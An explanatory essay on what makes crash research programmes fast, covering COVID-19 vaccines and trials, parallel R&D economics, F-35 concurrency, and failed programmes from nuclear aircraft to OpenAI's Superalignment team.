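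Pfizer's deal with the US government differed from most of the others. On 22 July, five days before Pfizer's phase 3 trial began, the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Key events in development of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). It would pay only if the vaccine worked, so Pfizer carried the risk of failure itself, although BioNTech had some German government funding. Pfizer announced its efficacy result a week before Moderna, which had much more American help with development, so American development money was not essential for the first success. A guaranteed customer probably did make it easier for Pfizer to invest.

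*Maintaining Warp Speed* also credits the programme's central leadership, which put a named person in charge of each product, with authority to release money quickly. Industry leaders said they preferred this to the usual fragmented system.

Once the FDA had authorised the vaccines, production became the bottleneck, and money could not remove every delay. The firms had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million. Moderna told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million by the end of 2020. Few factories had spare capacity to put vaccine into vials, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders and asked for 16 defence staff to work as quality controllers at two plants.

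### Could the trials have been shorter?

Some researchers thought in 2020 that the trials could go faster still. The most radical proposal was a human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials in March 2020, and a new campaign group, 1Day Sooner, signed up thousands of volunteers.

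Moderna's phase 3 trial took 112 days to produce an efficacy result. A challenge trial of the same vaccine would have taken roughly 63 days: 28 between doses, 14 for immunity to develop, and perhaps 21 to infect people and observe them. That would have saved about seven weeks if everything had been ready on 27 July, when the phase 3 trial began.

Supporters of challenge trials argued that the risk to young, healthy volunteers was small, that adults may accept such risks for others, as living kidney donors do, and that each week of delay would mean thousands more deaths. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill and knew little about long-term effects. Past research abuse also counted against the trials, as OSRD's medical committee had run challenge trials on prisoners. A trial in healthy people in their twenties also might not show whether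 a vaccine protected the old, who were most likely to die.

Challenge trials also faced a practical objection, because researchers first had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that infected people without making them very ill. The first COVID-19 challenge study began in Britain in March 2021, after the vaccines were already in use. It exposed 36 unvaccinated young adults to the virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill, which supports the claim that the risk was low. The late start suggests that preparation would have used up much of the time saved, though the British government announced its funding only in October 2020 and could have started sooner.

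A less radical idea was to analyse the results of the ordinary trials earlier. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned a first analysis after 32 cases, but dropped it after talks with the FDA, and had 94 cases by the time they looked. For a vaccine this good, 32 cases would have been enough to show that it worked. If a vaccine does nothing, each case is equally likely to be in the vaccine or placebo group, and the chance that 2 or fewer of 32 are in the vaccine group is about one in eight million.

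But the FDA also required safety data covering a median of two months after the second dose, and Pfizer did not expect to have these until the third week of November. An earlier efficacy result, from a challenge trial or an ordinary one, would not have brought authorisation forward unless the FDA had relaxed that rule.

The case for the rule is that most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, according to the GAO report. The case against it is that thousands of people were dying while the data came in, and the trial would have missed the rarest reactions anyway. Severe allergic reactions, for example, occurred after about 11 in every million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. Trial participants received about 43,000 doses, so fewer than one such reaction would be expected among them. A compromise would have been to offer the vaccine earlier to people at high risk of dying, for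 whom a small chance of an unknown side effect mattered less. Scarce doses would have limited the benefit, but even a few million would have protected many people at high risk.

### The pandemic compared with the war

Gross and Sampat see wartime methods in Operation Warp Speed's parallel approaches, at-risk manufacturing, and government involvement through production. They compare the publication of the virus's genome to the Tizard mission's delivery of the cavity magnetron, because in both cases someone abroad shared what researchers needed to start.

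The differences between the pandemic programme and OSRD are just as important. OSRD worked on dozens of problems, mainly for the military, while the pandemic programme concentrated on vaccines and had to get them to the whole population through 50 states and a fragmented health system. Firms also did more of the government-funded work than in the 1940s, because they now had most of the relevant skills.

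NIH, an established research agency, was also less central than its size would suggest. It spent roughly $4 billion on the pandemic, while the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a small agency that handled most of Warp Speed's contracts, committed $26.5 billion. NIH's usual peer review was too slow, so the agency prioritized one-year additions to existing grants, which did not need that review. Gross and Sampat suggest that agencies with settled routines may find it harder to change direction, but warn that nobody yet knows exactly why the government chose the smaller agency.

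They are more critical of the search for treatments. In 2020 the United States had no body like OSRD's medical committee to divide patients among researchers. Many separate trials of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine competed for the same limited supply of patients.

### The RECOVERY trial

Britain avoided much of this duplication by running one large trial of treatments for hospital patients, RECOVERY, from the University of Oxford. The trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the organisers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*.

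The trial's design made this possible. Doctors could enrol almost any patient in hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, unless they thought the trial would put that patient at particular risk. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care or to one of four existing drugs. The trial used no placebo, so staff did not have to disguise the treatment. The researchers used patient data the National Health Service already held, which reduced paperwork for busy wards.

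RECOVERY also compared several drugs with a single usual-care group, whereas separate trials would each have needed their own. Because the organisers could close one part of the trial without stopping the rest, they could drop a failed drug and add a new one under the same protocol.

By 8 June the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals. The researchers had assigned 2,104 of them to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to usual care for comparison. On 16 June the organisers announced that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. That was 89 days after the first patient enrolled and 98 days after the organisers submitted the protocol. On 5 June they had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help.

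Testing dexamethasone was easier than developing a vaccine. Doctors had used the drug for decades, so nobody had to establish its basic safety or build a factory, and the main outcome, death within 28 days, could be measured quickly. The speed came mainly from removing administrative work and recruiting through a national health service. Neither required new science or spending on the scale of Warp Speed.

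### Alvea's attempt without an emergency programme

*The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (Robertson, 2023) summarises advice from people who ran or studied Warp Speed about when to copy it. They say the problem should be obviously urgent and the fundamental research should already exist. The programme's tools, such as guaranteeing a market or funding several candidates, can also be used separately.

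Alvea, an American start-up, tried to develop a vaccine quickly without the support of such a programme. It was founded in late 2021 to make a DNA vaccine against the Omicron variant that would not need refrigeration. It reached a phase 1 trial in about six months, which the company described as a record for a start-up developing a new drug.

The people who ran Alvea attributed its speed to removing delays one at a time. Confidentiality agreements with suppliers can take two weeks, so Alvea automated the process and usually finished in hours. Drug companies typically compare three to five suppliers for a job, but Alvea looked for every supplier in the world, chose the best, and redesigned the work with them. The first manufacturers it approached wanted two years to make the DNA for the vaccine. Another offered to try in one year, and after it reorganised the process with Alvea, the work took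 just over two months.

These savings suggest that ordinary drug development involves a lot of avoidable waiting. Established firms already have a reason to hurry, since each month saved adds a month of sales before a patent expires. They may still move slowly because working faster costs more, is hard to repeat across many products, and wastes money when a drug fails.

Alvea dropped its vaccine during follow-up in the phase 1 trial, because the changing pandemic had weakened the case for it. The company looked for other uses for its methods, but in 2023 its leaders decided that its prospects did not justify more investment, so they closed it and returned the remaining money to investors. Alvea had shown that a small firm could reach a first human trial quickly, but it never attempted the larger trials that took up most of Moderna's year. Its leaders did not blame regulators for the length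 of those later stages, because they thought that most of drug development is checking that a product reliably works, and that much of what looks like red tape exists for that purpose.

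## What does it cost to go faster?

Economists use a time-cost curve to show the expected cost of reaching a research goal for each possible duration. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer introduced the curve in a 1962 book on weapons development. Over most of its range, a shorter schedule costs more, and each further month saved costs more than the one before.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives three reasons why going faster costs more. A sponsor can put more people on a task, but each extra person adds less than the last. Engineers can start a step before they have learned everything they need from the previous one, which risks mistakes. Or the sponsor can fund several solutions at once and end up not needing most of them.

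General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest, much as Raborn did for Polaris. This is true of a project with a lot of slack, because managers, buildings and test sites cost money even while little happens, but once the slack is gone, going faster costs more.

The time-cost curve is hard to measure because people rarely run the same research project twice at different speeds. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) relied on managers' estimates for 29 product innovations. They measured the slope as an elasticity, the percentage change in cost when the duration changes by 1 per cent. The managers expected shorter schedules to cost more, by amounts that varied between projects. The innovations were real, but the managers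 were estimating costs for schedules nobody had tried, so their estimates are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

### The chance that one of several attempts succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

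1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of 0.3 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, with three attempts and about 83 per cent with five. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points to that chance, and the fifth adds only 7.

Extra attempts help much less when they share an assumption. Suppose five teams all rely on the same theory, which has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each team has a 60 per cent chance of success, and if it is wrong they all fail. Each team's overall chance is still 30 per cent.

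| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success, independent attempts | Chance of at least one success, shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

While the teams share the theory, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. Two independent attempts would do better, at 51 per cent. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) thought this problem likely when one organisation runs all the attempts, because the attempts tend to follow the ideas its technical leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, masses of metal that soak up heat, to protect warheads re-entering the atmosphere.

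A sponsor can also make the attempts one after another and stop at the first success. If ten independent approaches each have a 20 per cent chance of success, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will work. Running all ten at once takes one period, but the sponsor pays for ten attempts. Running them in turn takes about 4.5 periods on average, and the sponsor pays for only about 4.5 attempts. It also lets researchers learn from each failure before they choose the next attempt.

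Splitting the attempts into two rounds achieves much of this saving. In simulations where each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, Scherer found that two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, although the expected time rose from 1 year to 1.42 years. Third and fourth rounds added little profit.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson made the best-known argument for parallel approaches in his 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development*. He imagined an air force developing a fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design proves good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. After testing its prototypes, the air force develops one design, choosing a good one if it has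 found any, and drops the rest.

Nelson compared different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. Scherer added the option of building prototypes one at a time, up to three, and stopping when one is good. Leaving out the single-prototype option, the last column of the table below gives the extra cost of each month saved compared with the next slower option.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Extra cost per month saved ($ million) |
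|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | – |
| One prototype only | 90.0 | 58.0 | – |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 0.5 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 2.2 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves an expected $12 million in later development. After that, the cost of going faster rises quickly. An air force that values each month saved at $1 million should build three prototypes, as Nelson concluded, and one that values it at $3 million should build four.

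Most of the advantage comes from dropping designs early. If the air force developed three designs to completion and used whichever finished first, the expected time would still be 46.5 months, but the expected cost would be $270 million instead of $91 million. Roberts and Weitzman explain that, in general, a sponsor pays for a project in stages while uncertainty about the result narrows, so it can stop before paying for the later stages.

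Nelson's example assumes that the early test is reliable. If it isn't, the sponsor may discard the best approach, so keeping a second one going for longer is worth more. The Manhattan Project's leaders judged thermal diffusion too slow in 1942 but needed it in 1944. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) lists this kind of insurance among the benefits of a parallel strategy, along with better information for the final choice.

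### Waiting only for the fastest attempt

Parallel attempts can save time even when every one of them will eventually work. Suppose an attempt is equally likely to take 12, 18 or 30 months, which averages 20. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one takes 12 months is 19 in 27. The chance that the fastest takes 18 is 7 in 27, and the chance that all three take 30 is 1 in 27. The expected wait is therefore:

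(19 × 12 + 7 × 18 + 1 × 30) ÷ 27 = 14.2 months

The sponsor saves almost six months on average, a speed-up factor of 1.4. Five attempts would bring the wait down to 12.8 months, but no number of attempts could bring it below 12. The saving also depends on how much the durations vary. If each attempt took 19, 20 or 21 months, running three would save less than a month.

### Concurrency and the F-35

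With concurrency, late tests may force a design change, and the manufacturer then has to alter what it has already built. Suppose starting production early would be worth $120 million if the design holds, but would cost $200 million in corrections if it doesn't. Starting early is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious fault is below 37.5 per cent.

The F-35 fighter is a well-documented case in which concurrency went badly. Two companies built competing prototypes in the 1990s, so the programme began with parallel approaches. Development of the chosen design started in October 2001, with a plan to overlap testing and production heavily. Figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, show how far purchases ran ahead of flight tests:

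| Fiscal year | US aircraft bought so far | Cost so far ($ billion) | Flight testing completed before that year's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28 | 7.1 | Less than 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | 14.3 | 2% |
| 2011 | 90 | 21.3 | 9% |
| 2012 | 121 | 27.6 | 22% |

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) reports that the programme had incurred at least $373 million in costs to correct faults in aircraft it had already bought. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) put these costs at about $900 million for the first four production contracts, or $15.5 million for each of 58 American aircraft. The programme office expected another $827 million on the next six contracts. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B* reports a later Pentagon estimate of $1.41 billion for the first twelve production lots, which is less than the $900 million and $827 million combined.

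These are large sums, but they are less than 1 per cent of the programme's cost growth. The estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in December 2023, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). GAO names high concurrency as a major driver of that growth, along with decisions made without enough knowledge of the product. If concurrency did contribute that much, most of the damage was indirect. Design changes kept disrupting the factory, and the first 39 production aircraft arrived an average of 11 months late. The armed services were also spending about $8 billion on older types of aircraft to cover the gap. But inflation and later upgrades also raised the total, so the audits don't isolate the cost of concurrency.

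The F-35 programme didn't get the speed it had paid for either. The 2001 plan called for full-rate production in 2012, but the original development programme ended only in March 2024. The Pentagon also cut its near-term orders to limit the risk. In 2002 it planned to buy 1,591 aircraft by 2017, but by 2012 it had cut that number to 365.

A later upgrade had some of the same problems. The design of its main processor was not mature when production began. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of the upgrade. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that software delays also left new jets unable to perform their missions in fiscal 2025.

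One bad case doesn't show that concurrency usually fails. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compared 14 weapons programmes of the 1970s, measuring concurrency as the share of operational testing planned for after the production decision.

| Concurrency | Programmes | Average unit cost, as a multiple of plan | Average delay, as a share of planned length |
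|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 2.9 | 49% |
| Medium | 5 | 2.3 | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 1.9 | 59% |

Concurrency explained about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. The average cost of highly concurrent programmes was high largely because of the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times as much as planned. Without it, their average falls to 2.1 times the plan, close to that of the least concurrent programmes. The study measures delay against each programme's own plan, so its figures can't show how much time concurrency saved. A concurrent programme could overrun its schedule by half and still finish sooner than a sequential one that ran on time. Glass lists the Polaris and Minuteman missiles among the programmes that others cite as successes.

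### Adding people to a project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this rule, known as Brooks's law, was an oversimplification, but the reasons behind it apply to much technical work.

New people need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. Suppose three people have nine person-months of work left, which would take them three months. Their manager adds two more people, and one of the original three spends a month teaching them. The other two original members complete two person-months of work in that time, leaving seven, which five people can do in 1.4 months. The project then takes 2.4 months instead of 3. But dividing the work among five people may also mean redoing some of it and testing more. If that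 adds three person-months, the project takes three months, as it would have without the new people.

Timing also matters. If the three had only one month of work left, the same decision would mean finishing in 1.2 months instead of one, even without any extra work. Using a computer model of a software project, Tarek Abdel-Hamid similarly found in *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing* (1989) that adding people late always raised the cost but did not always delay completion.

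Communication also takes time. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible links between pairs, so five people have 10 links, ten have 45 and fifty have 1,225. If everyone worked a 40-hour week and spent one hour of it with each colleague, a team of 10 would have 310 hours in total left for other work, a team of 20 would have 420, and a team of 30 would have only 330.

Managers can avoid many of these links by dividing the work. Fifty people in five teams of ten, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 235 links instead of 1,225. This works if the parts of the project fit together in ways that rarely change, which is why the Polaris office fixed its interfaces early. It works even better for tasks like testing malaria compounds, where laboratories need little from one another beyond a shared record of results.

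### Time compression diseconomies

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued that spending on research at a steady rate builds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half the time. They called this effect "time compression diseconomies". They gave the example of business students, who may learn less in one year than in two, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

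Dierickx and Cool wanted to explain why a rich firm can't quickly catch up with a rival that started earlier. Their argument also helps explain why groundwork already done by others is so valuable to a fast programme. Researchers often need one result before they know what to study next, so a sponsor in a hurry can't replace those years of work by spending more money.

Later evidence partly supports them. Freek Vermeulen and Harry Barkema found in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope* (2002) that Dutch companies profited less from their foreign subsidiaries when they expanded abroad faster. This is evidence about how quickly organisations can absorb experience, but not about research itself.

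*The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (Mansfield, 1988) compared about 200 Japanese and American firms. The Japanese firms were much faster and spent much less than the American ones when they built on technology from outside the firm, but apparently had no advantage when they used their own. Some firms can therefore be both faster and cheaper than others, especially when someone else has done the groundwork, but each firm might still have had to spend more to go faster than it did.

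### When a sponsor should pay for speed

A sponsor should keep shortening the schedule until saving another month would cost more than that month is worth. This is why it made sense for governments to pay for manufacturing COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished, and why a small university project can usually try one idea at a time.

Going faster costs less when early tests are cheap. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for parallel approaches was clearest when the sponsor wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. In his later fighter example, a second prototype at $10 million saves 7.2 months and reduces the expected cost. If each prototype cost $40 million, the second would save the same amount of time but add $28 million to the expected cost,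 or about $4 million for each month saved.

When a sponsor is very unsure which design will work, there is a stronger case for trying several at once, provided they are different enough that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The case is stronger still when successful results vary greatly in value, because several attempts give the sponsor a better chance of a very good one. But uncertainty weakens the case for starting production before development is finished, since an untested design is more likely to need changes after production has begun. The sponsor should usually spend on more prototypes first, and start production early only once tests have made a major redesign unlikely or when delay would be worse than the rework.

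## Which organisational features recur, and did they cause the speed?

People usually credit the speed of famous programmes to some mix of eight features: parallel approaches, concurrency, a goal with a clear test of success, one leader with authority, money provided before it was needed, relaxed rules, a committed user and strong groundwork.

| Programme | Clear test | One leader | Money ahead of need | Parallel approaches | Concurrency | Relaxed rules | Committed user | Strong groundwork |
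|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penicillin | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| XP-80 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polaris | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
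| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range. For example, the Navy paid rival firms to develop the hardest components of Polaris but backed only one missile.

All seven programmes had a goal that outsiders could check and a user who wanted the result. Most also had scientific groundwork to build on, though the bomb and Polaris had less because some of the necessary science was done after work had begun. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction when Roosevelt approved the bomb effort, and in 1956 the light warhead that Polaris needed had been predicted but not yet built.

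Trying several approaches in parallel and having a single leader were less common. Radar, the XP-80 and Apollo mostly improved one design at a time. Penicillin had no overall leader, since an agricultural laboratory, two wartime agencies and some 20 firms each controlled part of the work. Evidently, neither feature is necessary for a programme to be fast.

### Why successful cases can mislead

Suppose sponsors launch 100 crash programmes and give 80 of them a powerful leader. Twenty of the 100 succeed, and the leaders do not affect which ones. About 16 of the 20 successes and 64 of the 80 failures will still have had a powerful leader, because most programmes did. Someone who studies only the successes will find a powerful leader in about 80 per cent of them and may conclude that leadership explains the result.

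Now suppose that 50 of the 100 programmes have strong groundwork, which raises the chance of success from 4 to 36 per cent. Eighteen of the 20 successes will have it, but only 32 of the 80 failures. Among the successes, groundwork (90 per cent) looks only a little more important than leadership (80 per cent). We have to compare the successes with the failures to see that groundwork affects the outcome and that leadership, which is equally common in both groups, does not.

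Studies of successful laboratories often don't compare them with less successful ones. *A management strategy for producing scientific breakthroughs* (King's College London, 2024) credits the success of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which is famous for its Nobel prizes, to small teams, reviews every five years and promotion from within, among other things. The study draws on the laboratory's archives and interviews with managers. Its explanation may be right, but it covers only one laboratory, and many undistinguished laboratories also have small teams.

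A project may also have money and able leaders because it already looked promising. *HIV vaccines* (Johnston, Scarlatti and colleagues, 2021) notes that most people recover from COVID-19, which showed early on that a vaccine was possible. Enormous financial incentives followed, so some of the money in the COVID-19 programme was a response to good prospects.

### Five programmes that missed their goals

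The obvious check is to look for the same features in programmes that failed.

| Programme | Goal | Deadline | Spending | Result | Missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft nuclear propulsion (US, 1946–61) | A nuclear-powered bomber | 1963 | $1.04 billion | No nuclear-powered flight | A good enough reactor and a stable goal |
| War on Cancer (US, from 1971) | A cure for cancer | None in law; supporters promised 1976 | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | No general cure | Basic knowledge of cancer |
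| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–92) | Computers that reason and use ordinary language | 1992 | Over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Working prototypes that industry did not adopt | A sound central theory and a committed user |
| HIV vaccine (US target of 1997) | An effective vaccine | 2007 | $327 million worldwide in 2000, rising to $961 million in 2007 | No licensed vaccine | A known way to produce immunity |
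| Superalignment (OpenAI, 2023–24) | Methods for controlling AI much smarter than people | 2027 | A promised fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months | The promised computing power and a clear test |

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber because it could stay in the air far longer than one burning ordinary fuel. The programme's organisation resembled that of the Manhattan Project. Two engine makers pursued rival designs. General Electric's passed air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry the heat to the engines. From late 1952, one Air Force officer headed both the Air Force and Atomic Energy Commission offices for the work. The sponsors also built test facilities before they had anything to test.

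In March 1961 the US government cancelled its programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Jet engines had run on nuclear heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* lists eight successive versions of the programme, lasting 13 months on average, between April 1952 and the cancellation. Some aimed at early flight, some at a weapon and some only at research. One building for testing flight engines cost $8.1 million, and by late 1962 it had been used only for storage.

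Contracts caused delays too. General Electric's staff were ready to start essential reactor experiments in December 1952 but began them only around July 1954. GAO thought that a long disagreement with the Atomic Energy Commission over liability might have caused the wait.

Officials disagreed about the main cause of failure. In July 1959 the commission's chairman complained that changes of objective had repeatedly postponed the first flight. That month the Pentagon's head of research argued that most of the roughly $900 million spent so far had gone on "short cuts to early flight", and very little on a high-performance reactor. He thought the programme was at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly".

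Both explanations are plausible, and they are connected. Each new flight date gave engineers a reason to spend money on flight equipment instead of the reactor. A steady goal would have avoided some of this waste, but the Air Force would still have needed a better reactor. Meanwhile, ballistic missiles and ordinary bombers were improving, so the Air Force had less and less use for the aircraft.

The deadline was also optimistic from the start. According to the chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a 1948 study forecast that a nuclear aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. The Air Force's date of 1963 was at the early end of that range, and the government ended the programme after spending about half the forecast amount.

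### Cancer and HIV

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. According to the Nixon Foundation, he called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, increased research funding, created a network of cancer centres and gave the National Cancer Institute authority over national planning. The most optimistic supporters had promised a cure by the 1976 bicentennial, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021).

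Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer institute at Columbia University, compared Nixon's war on cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity (Bunk History, *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*). In 1971 nobody knew how cancer starts in a cell. Researchers did not show until 1976 that the cancer-causing gene of a chicken virus had come from a normal animal gene. Cancer is also many diseases, so no single trial could have shown that all of them were cured.

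The War on Cancer failed as a crash programme, but it paid for groundwork that later treatments used. *Moonshot Science*, an article on such programmes, notes that death rates from several major cancers have declined, and the overall US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991.

President Clinton also invoked the Moon landing when he set a national goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years. In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland* (1997), he said the only question was when scientists would develop one. He announced a new research centre at the National Institutes of Health, but Pink Sheet's *AIDS Vaccine Research Center to Be Formed at NIH, Clinton Announces* reported that it would have no separate funds. The head of the US vaccine effort already thought the timetable was optimistic, according to *Stalled vaccine effort gets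 new boost in U.S* (1997).

Worldwide spending on HIV vaccine research did rise, nearly tripling between 2000 and 2007, according to *HIV Vaccine Funding Landscape in 2010* (2011) by IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer. In 2007, the year of Clinton's deadline, researchers halted two important trials. *Adapting to Realities* (Feuer, Fisher and colleagues, 2009) found that the share of funding for basic research rose from 21 per cent in 2006 to 32 per cent in 2008. No vaccine had been licensed by the end of 2025. IAVI's *HIV prevention at a crossroads* (2025) reported that annual funding had fallen by almost a third from its 2007 peak, after inflation. The US government also planned to stop funding its main vaccine consortia in June 2026. AVAC, an HIV prevention group, estimated that this funding made up about a tenth of worldwide spending.

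The obstacle was biological. Developers of viral vaccines usually try to reproduce the immunity people gain by recovering from infection. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* explains that this fails for HIV because the natural immune response does not clear the virus or reliably prevent a second infection. HIV also varies enormously, and a coat of sugars hides its weak points from antibodies.

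HIV and COVID-19 make a useful comparison because the people and institutions overlapped. *Leveraging lessons learned from the COVID-19 pandemic for HIV* describes how the COVID-19 programme used clinical trial networks and methods of stabilising viral proteins that HIV researchers had developed. *Pandemics and the English Language* adds that scientists of comparable skill had worked on HIV for almost 40 years. COVID-19 had more money and urgency, but the difference in results is so large that the main explanation must be that HIV was a much harder problem.

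In the search for COVID-19 treatments, Britain and the United States faced the same disease and tested many of the same drugs, but they organised their trials differently. Britain's RECOVERY trial had clear answers on two drugs within about three months, while many small American trials competed for patients. Good organisation can therefore save a lot of time when researchers already know what to test and how.

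### The Fifth Generation and Superalignment

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer. Kazuhiro Fuchi led it from a central institute, with researchers on loan from the country's main computer firms. They based their machines on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. They aimed to build machines that could make 100 million to 1 billion such inferences per second, and could also converse and translate.

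The institute built working parallel computers, but not the intelligent machines it had described. When the programme ended in 1992, Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that it had not produced technology the Japanese computer industry wanted. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that firms had little reason to buy specialised ones. The researchers built several different machines, but all depended on logic programming.

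OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what its developers intend. Senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one. On language tasks, the strong model often performed far better than the weak one. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for more.

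This failure is weak evidence about whether the problem could be solved in four years, because the team had less than one. It shows the difference between being promised resources and controlling them. Admiral Raborn could enforce his priority for Polaris, while Superalignment had to compete with OpenAI's products for resources. The team also lacked a clear test, since nobody had an AI much smarter than people to try its methods on.

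### What separated the failures from the successes

Money and parallel approaches do little to distinguish the two groups. The aircraft programme had both, along with concurrency and a single leader. Cancer and HIV researchers had rising budgets and pursued many ideas at once, and the Fifth Generation project had a determined leader and ten years of state support.

Groundwork differs much more between the successes and the failures. None of the five failures began with a method that experts had good reason to think would work at the required scale. Most also lacked a clear test, a committed user, or both. The HIV programme had a clear test, but private firms saw little profit in a vaccine and provided only 4 per cent of research funding in 2008.

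Hindsight makes this conclusion look firmer than it is. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to identify knowledge that a failed programme lacked and to think that a successful one had enough. Warnings made at the time are better evidence, and experts did warn about the dates for the aircraft and the HIV vaccine. But experts also misjudge what is ready. American reviewers in early 1941 saw no reason to expect an atomic bomb in time for the war, and OSRD's leaders wrongly expected chemists to synthesise penicillin before anyone could grow enough of it.

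Twelve programmes are too few for a statistical test, and they differ in almost everything else. They support, at most, the rough conclusion that groundwork largely determined whether a fast success was possible, while organisation affected how much of the potential time saving a programme achieved.

### What larger samples show

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from dams and railways to IT systems and Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report how many met their plans:

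| Outcome | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On budget or better | 47.9% |
| On budget and on time, or better | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits, or better | 0.5% |

Fewer than one in five of the projects that kept to budget also kept to schedule. The average cost overrun was 60 per cent in aerospace and 53 per cent in defence, but only 1 per cent in solar power. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute solar's low overrun to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels. They recommend planning carefully for a long time and then building quickly.

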